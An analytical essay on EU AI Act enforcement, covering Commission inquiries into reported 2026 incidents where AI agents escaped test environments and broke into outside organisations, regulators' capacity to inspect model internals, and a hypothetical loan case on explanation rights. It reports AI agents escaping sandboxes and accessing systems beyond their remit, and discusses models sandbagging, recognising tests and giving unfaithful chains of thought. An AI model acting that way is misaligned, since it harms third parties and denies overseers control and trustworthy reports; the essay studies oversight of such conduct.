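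*AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Most of them may not have had to answer questions about safety. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the requests to over 30 companies concerned copyright, and separate requests went to some developers of the "most advanced" models. Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that some of these developers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. She did not name the recipients.

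The safety requests covered:

- how the company protects its models and infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI
- how much access it gives to external evaluators
- what it does with safety recommendations from outside
- how it monitors the use of a model after release

The question about external evaluators is the most closely related to model internals. A company that had let evaluators record activations could say so, and one that had offered only a chat interface would have to admit it or risk a fine for a misleading answer. The AI Office would learn what evaluators were allowed to examine, but not what the activations showed. The other questions concern the company's conduct, and the company can answer them with documents.

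The Commission can fine a company under Article 101 for ignoring a request. According to Euractiv, it sends a second request before imposing a penalty for not replying.

### Questions about the escaped agents

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then announced that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials quoted by Euronext said both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public.

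According to a Euronews report cited in Constantin (2026), *'AI must remain under human direction'*, the companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. The news agency dpa-AFX reported the demand for information on 9 October (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). On the same day, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel that the requests to leading providers included a question about whether models ran in environments they could not break out of.

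More details of the questions emerged in November. According to a Commission spokesperson's account, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

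Most of this concerns events and company procedures. The incident questions are about what the models did, but a company can answer them from its logs without analysing activations. For the question about monitoring, however, activations become more important as evidence when a chain of thought is unreadable or misleading. The Commission could have asked which white-box methods the companies were developing for this purpose, but no such question appears in the published accounts.

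They also do not mention whether an agent that attacked a real company recognised that the target was real or took it for part of the exercise, which may be the most interesting question about the incidents. The attack could look the same in both cases. Anthropic's researchers have tools for examining whether a model represents its situation as a test. If they have applied these tools, the Commission could request the results under Article 91 without needing access to the model.

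On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Bloomberg's sources, these could begin in December or January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, which means that it had not yet carried out an evaluation under Article 92 in either case. Each request nevertheless restarts the five-year period within which the Commission can impose a fine.

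### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Lawyers told reporters in October that the Act's research exemption might protect the companies.

Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The break-ins had real-world effects, but the Act's definition of such testing describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, and these companies had not planned to test their models on third parties.

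The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "the development", release or use of these models. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The companies could reply that it refers only to choices during development that make the released model dangerous. Both readings are plausible. But if a model was already on the market when the test took place, the wording of the exemption doesn't cover it, and the Commission's position is much stronger.

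The scope of the exemption also determines how early the Commission can inspect a model. Stan describes the new powers as allowing evaluation before release, when discovering a hidden aim would be most useful. If the exemption is read broadly, a provider could refuse access until launch day. The Commission could still demand information about the provider's other models, but customers would already be using the new one by the time the Commission examined it.

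### Official guidance and what signatories say

The Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 offers signatories limited help in understanding how the Commission interprets the Code's evaluation clauses. The report draws on practices in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist, but the checklist covers who in a company is responsible for risk, not when those people should examine activations. In November the Commission was still asking experts what access embedded evaluators should have, so it had apparently not decided.

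The implementing regulation binds the Commission and providers in official evaluations, and it does not interpret the Code. It is still indirectly useful, because a company that tells its own evaluators that access to model internals is never appropriate would have to explain why the Commission lists weights among the things an evaluation may need.

Shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety, security and transparency work aligns with the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). Such public statements are a poor guide to the evidence a company gives the regulator. That evidence belongs in the Model Reports, and the public sees at most a summary of them.

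Anthropic is the clearest public example of a signatory using model internals as safety evidence. Its system cards include the steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the analysis of the leaked answer. The cards explain its models to the public and are not declarations of compliance with the Code. But if Anthropic relied on the experiments in its risk assessment, the AI Office would receive evidence from activations in the company's Model Reports without having to demand access.

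### Could the AI Office examine a model itself?

Before August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to volunteer access to their models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered access to a model while Anthropic faced pressure to do the same for Claude Mythos. A Commission spokesperson said the new powers would secure access to Mythos "if needed". The Commission had not yet decided which EU body would receive access to OpenAI's model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* lists the candidates as the AI Office, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the Commission department responsible for technology.

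The Commission has since added expertise. A new enforcement team started work in Brussels, Fortune (2026) reported, and the AI Office appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. The 60 members of the Scientific Panel have experience in fields such as frontier AI and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of the panel about loss-of-control incidents, the monitorability of models and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

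None of this shows that the office can analyse a frontier model's activations. A specialist could train a simple probe on a few hundred prompts with modest computing power, provided the model was already running. A natural language autoencoder is much more demanding, because it requires training two more copies of the model. The specialist also has to know which layer to read and how to tell a real finding from an artefact of the data, and people with that experience can earn far more at the companies they would be inspecting.

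Employee-level access could make up for some of this. If a company's staff have already trained a sparse autoencoder on a model, the Commission can ask to use it, since Article 92 covers "tools" and the regulation allows whatever access employees have. The office would then not have to build its own. But it would miss whatever the tool misses, so it would need at least one independent check, such as planting a known behaviour in a copy of the model to see whether the tool finds it. For the providers it knows least about, those that have never studied their models' internals, the office would have to build the tools itself.

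The office needs more than white-box skills. If its team is small, it could sensibly begin with the less demanding techniques that did well in AuditBench, such as prefilling, and examine activations only in models it suspects of failing deliberately.

Some campaigners want the EU to build this capacity soon. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society and other groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories, who include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as evaluation results and computing power use. They also urge the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

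## One loan decision, three kinds of understanding

Suppose that in spring 2028 a woman asks her bank for a loan of €12,000. The bank uses a new scoring tool from a software company, which built it on another developer's general-purpose model with systemic risk. The model reads her bank statements, sorts each payment into a category and gives her a score out of 1,000. The bank refuses anyone who scores below 500 or whose loan repayments exceed 40% of their income. An employee looks at the tool's recommendation and refuses the loan.

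The woman earns €2,000 a month and repays €650 on an earlier loan. She also sends €200 a month to her mother, who lives abroad. The model has classified these transfers as repayments of a private loan, so the tool puts her repayments at €850, or 42.5% of her income. Her score is 470, partly because she missed two payments last year.

By then the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, and the tool is too new to benefit from the exemption for older systems.

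### What each of them can demand

The applicant can demand an explanation from the bank. If the employee merely signed off the recommendation, the GDPR entitles the applicant to learn how the bank used her data to reach the result. If the employee really weighed it, she can rely on Article 86 of the AI Act. Her ordinary right of access should also cover the category the model gave to the transfers, where she would find the mistake. But she can't find out whether the tool makes the same mistake with other people who support relatives abroad, because that would require other customers' data.

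The software company must give the bank instructions for interpreting the scores. The bank can also change details in the application and run it again. It can't see how the model distinguishes a gift from a repayment, because the model runs on the servers of the model's developer. The software company may not know either. It has the developer's documentation and whatever help the developer agreed in writing to provide.

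The AI Office can demand the Model Report and further information from the developer and, if necessary, access to the model. It has no part in the loan dispute, since national authorities supervise the bank's tool. Its officials might learn that the model is good at finding security flaws and often recognises when it is being tested, but they would probably never hear of the applicant. Even a thorough search of the model's internals could miss a hidden aim.

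| | Applicant | Bank | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | the bank | the software company | the model's developer |
| Object explained | this refusal | the scoring tool and its outputs | the model's capabilities, tendencies and safeguards |
| Test of a good answer | she can understand it and contest the refusal | staff can interpret a score and overrule it | the evidence supports the claim that the risks are acceptable |
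| Treatment of secrets | under the GDPR, an authority or court decides what she may see | mainly a matter for the contract | the developer must disclose them, and officials must protect them |
| Consequence of failure | a complaint or lawsuit, possibly a fine for the bank | a contract dispute, possibly a fine for the software company | a fine, or restriction or withdrawal of the model |
| Still unknown | whether others suffer the same error | how the model classifies payments | whether a hidden aim escaped the search |

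### The case for a shared technique

Sharkey and colleagues expected research on model internals to help with both tasks. They suggest it could help people enforce their GDPR rights by making the reasons for a model's outputs easier to obtain. It could also help developers evaluate their models under the AI Act, for instance by showing whether a model is deliberately underperforming.

In the loan case, such research would be most useful for checking the bank's letter. Suppose the letter says that the applicant's score was lower because the tool treated the transfers as loan repayments. The bank can relabel the transfers as gifts, remove her mother's account number and run the application again. But if the score rises, the bank can't tell whether it rose because of the new label or because the money no longer seems to go abroad. The bank could make the changes one at a time, but a bank statement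 contains thousands of details, many of them connected.

An analyst with white-box access could try activation patching. She runs the model on the original and the edited statement and records the activations. She then runs the original again, replacing some of its activations at one point in the network with those from the edited version. If she transfers only the part that distinguishes gifts from repayments and the score rises from 470 to 485, the letter states the cause correctly. If the score rises only when she transfers the part that represents foreign accounts, the letter is misleading and the bank may be discriminating unlawfully.

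A safety evaluator could do the same with the activations that seem to represent being tested, and see whether a model that fails hacking problems starts to solve them.

The method is hard to apply. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that language models spread their computation over many components, so an intervention can change more than the analyst intended. The most precise methods also tend to need a lot of computation on large models. Orgad and colleagues note that most interpretability methods require direct access to weights and activations. In the loan case, only the developer has that access, and it has no duty to give the applicant an explanation.

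### The case against it

The applicant could not use the analyst's result in its original form. Orgad and colleagues give "layers 7 and 9 interact together" as an example of what a developer learns from current methods. Someone would have to turn such a finding into a sentence like "we treated the money you send your mother as a loan repayment". The bank could often have reached that explanation by rerunning the application, without access to the model's internals.

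An explanation can also be true but unhelpful. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) had 20 language models explain refusals under seven sets of rules for US benefits and access to computer systems. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough to exclude it, but one model's explanation mentioned only the assets. If the family had brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would still have been refused because of the home.

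In six of the seven rule systems, when a refusal had several reasons, giving people one correct reason almost never showed them how to succeed. For these refusals, checking whether the stated reasons were correct was about as good as chance at identifying the explanations that would leave someone refused.

The loan applicant has the same problem. If she proves that the transfers are gifts, her repayments fall to 32.5% of her income, but her score rises only to 485 and the bank refuses her again. Activation patching would have confirmed that the first letter was accurate, but she needed a letter that listed every ground for the refusal, including the missed payments. Arunkumar found that asking for every rule helped all the open models that had room to improve. Credit scores don't divide into separate rules as neatly as benefit conditions do, so Arunkumar's figures may not carry over to lending.

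The two inquiries are also about different things. If the AI Office learns that the model behaves worse when it does not suspect a test, that would not explain why the bank refused a particular applicant. Even a thousand accurate letters from the bank would not show whether the model would sabotage its developer.

Legal explanation duties and safety inspection come closest in the AI Act's technical documentation. Sovrano and colleagues classify this documentation as a detailed, general description of the system, written before any decision, unlike an explanation under Article 86. A safety researcher's findings would fit much better there than in a letter to a customer.

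### Could the bank send the chain of thought?

Suppose the model writes a chain of thought before it gives the score, and the chain of thought includes the sentence "Regular payments to a private individual abroad suggest an informal loan." The bank could copy this into its letter with almost no effort, and the applicant would see the mistake immediately.

Neither the GDPR nor Article 86 prescribes a form for the explanation, so a chain of thought is not ruled out. Under the Court's test, it would have to be concise and intelligible. It would also have to describe what the bank actually did with her data, which is the difficult condition to meet.

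Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter to the answer, the answer must depend on the steps, the text must include every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. They argue that chains of thought often fail these conditions and are not sufficient explanations without further checks. In one experiment they cite, researchers added a hint to the question that suggested an answer, and the models usually gave that answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues mention a warning that such tests can exaggerate the problem.

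The law probably requires less than these four conditions, at least about the computation itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up the approximate sum of similar numbers, but the explanation it produced when asked was the school method of carrying digits. If the bank's model did the same with the applicant's repayments, its explanation of the arithmetic would be false, but she could still check the total. Leaving out a factor would be much more serious. If her score depended on the country her mother lives in and the explanation mentioned only debts, she would contest the wrong thing.

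*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a way to look for such omissions. The researchers have models decide 2,500 synthetic loan applications, then use statistical tests to find characteristics that affect the decisions but do not appear in the chains of thought. A bank or its supplier could run a similar test before using a tool on real customers.

Some researchers think chains of thought deserve more trust when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing, because the text is then part of the computation. This argument is of limited use to the bank, because a capable model can probably mark down an applicant with two missed payments without writing anything, so the text may play no part in the decision.

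One could also object that the bank employee may be rationalising when she explains her reasons. Barez and colleagues reply that people's statements can be compared with other evidence, such as official documents. They add that it is acceptable to inspect a model's activations but not a person's thoughts.

The bank could reasonably use the chain of thought as a draft. It would test each claim by changing the relevant data and rerunning the application, remove the claims that failed, and add the other grounds for refusal and the employee's part in the decision. Sending the text unchecked would be risky, because the bank would be vouching for an account it had no reason to believe.

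### When an agent makes the decision in many steps

The bank might later replace the scoring tool with an agent that queries a credit agency, searches public registers, compares the results with the application and writes a recommendation. Suppose the agent takes 12 steps and in the third retrieves a court record about another woman with the applicant's name. The remaining steps would be sensible if the record were about the applicant.

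LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction. Applied to the final step, they would correctly rank the unpaid court debt as the most important factor. The applicant would know that something was wrong, but she would need the record itself to prove that it concerns someone else. *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, a survey by Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), argues that an agent's whole sequence of actions often needs explaining. They expect compliance to depend more on reconstructing the inputs, tool calls, approvals and outcomes than on presenting a chain of thought. This is their judgement rather than a test result, but it fits the example well.

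The AI Act already requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act has no separate rules for AI agents. According to Syed and colleagues, the AI Omnibus mentions agentic AI only as an example in a list of codes that define what a notified body may assess.

Logs may serve both purposes better than activations do. The bank can use them to find the wrong court record, and a safety regulator investigating an agent that broke into another company's computers would start with the same kind of evidence. The applicant cares only that the bank corrects the error, but a safety regulator would also want to know whether the agent noticed that the record belonged to someone else, since an agent that noticed and carried on is more worrying than one that made a mistake. Logs might not show this, and activations might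 help.

### Findings that others can check and use

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how often defensible analyses of the same model disagree. It tested circuit discovery, a method that searches for the group of connected components that produces a behaviour, on one grammatical task in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019.

An analyst using this method must make many choices, such as how to disable a component and how to measure the effect. Mahale took the options for seven such choices from published work and ran 15,840 combinations, of which 7,561 produced a usable circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into the kind of statement a provider might put in its technical documentation, about where in the network the behaviour arises and how many components it involves.

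Two randomly chosen analyses led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) located the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) located it in the late layers. Using the same measure of success for every analysis only reduced the disagreement to 59.4%. When Mahale compared only the locations of circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed.

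The study covers only one small model and does not cover probes or steering. The circuits were also more stable than random ones of the same size, so the method does detect some structure in the model. But a provider could choose the method's settings, file whichever statement it liked best and truthfully say that it had used a published method.

Mahale proposes a rule to prevent this. A provider would list all the defensible ways of doing the analysis, run them and file a statement only if

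share of analyses that support it ≥ 1 − α

where α is the disagreement the authority will tolerate. With α at 0.2, eight analyses out of ten would have to agree. The rule has the advantage that the authority need not decide which method is right. It would not catch an error that all the methods share.

Lan and colleagues want to make findings auditable through a public platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticism of published work. The community would turn the lessons into guidelines. Software would trace the assumptions behind each claim, and people relying on the claim would be warned if an assumption proved false. For example, a judge who had admitted an expert report would want to know if the method behind it later failed.

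The platform is still a proposal, but Lan and colleagues have built a small auditing tool, in which a language model reads a written explanation of a circuit and looks for evidence on ten points. The explanation in their example passed eight. It lacked evidence that the result held when the random starting values changed, and that the researchers had explored ties when deciding which components to remove. The tool checks the written explanation but does not repeat the experiments.

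Orgad and colleagues instead ask whether a finding enables anyone to do something useful. They call a finding actionable if it leads people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, and judge it by how concrete the proposed action is and how well it has been tested. They say researchers should name their audience and show that their method beats simpler ones. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer who found the work insufficiently actionable.

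The statement "The model has a feature for foreign payees" would be weak on both counts. The software company could do much more with a finding that hiding the payee's country from the model cuts the share of gifts misread as loans from 9% to 2% on a test set (invented figures).

A court and a safety regulator would need different things from these proposals. The court has to decide about one loan application, so a finding doesn't have to hold for other applicants. The applicant's expert must be able to repeat the analysis on the version of the model that the bank used for her application, so the developer has to keep that version. The result must be a claim about her data that the bank's expert can dispute.

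A finding is useful to the AI Office only if it also holds for inputs nobody has tried. The office would want to know how often the method finds flaws that researchers have planted in test models, how often it raises false alarms, and what should follow a positive result, such as a delayed release. It could use a method that wrongly flags one harmless model in five, because it can follow up with other tests. A judge ruling on a single loan refusal could hardly rely on such a method alone.

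### Do the two aims compete?

Some people worry that explanation duties and safety inspection compete for attention and experts. They can point out that in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules but kept the duties on general-purpose models on schedule. Political attention is limited, and a refused loan looks trivial beside an AI agent that has broken into another company's systems. An expert in model internals who joins the AI Office is also unavailable to a data protection authority.

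Companies can also use progress in one kind of understanding as an excuse for lacking another. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords inquiry that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Sharkey and colleagues call this false and warn that companies can use selective transparency to mislead. A bank's supplier might cite the model developer's published safety research as proof that its tool is well understood, even though that research did not cover how the model processes bank statements.

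The Commission, however, gave practical reasons for the postponement and did not say it wanted to concentrate on dangerous models. The work also falls to different institutions, with courts, data protection authorities and financial supervisors dealing with the loan and the AI Office dealing with the model. Checking the bank's letter requires a lawyer and access to the scoring tool, so it need not take time from the few people who can interpret activations.

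Each side could save the other work. If 40 customers of six banks complain that tools built on the same model misread transfers abroad, the model is the most likely cause, and any laboratory test would have taken more work to produce that evidence. Similarly, a developer that discovered the fault inside its model could warn every company that builds on it.

The argument that the aims compete is therefore stronger for legislation than for enforcement, because authorities could avoid much of the conflict in enforcement by sharing their findings. Few channels for sharing them exist yet. The bank does not receive the full Model Report, and the applicant's complaint reaches the AI Office only if someone treats it as a serious incident or passes it on.
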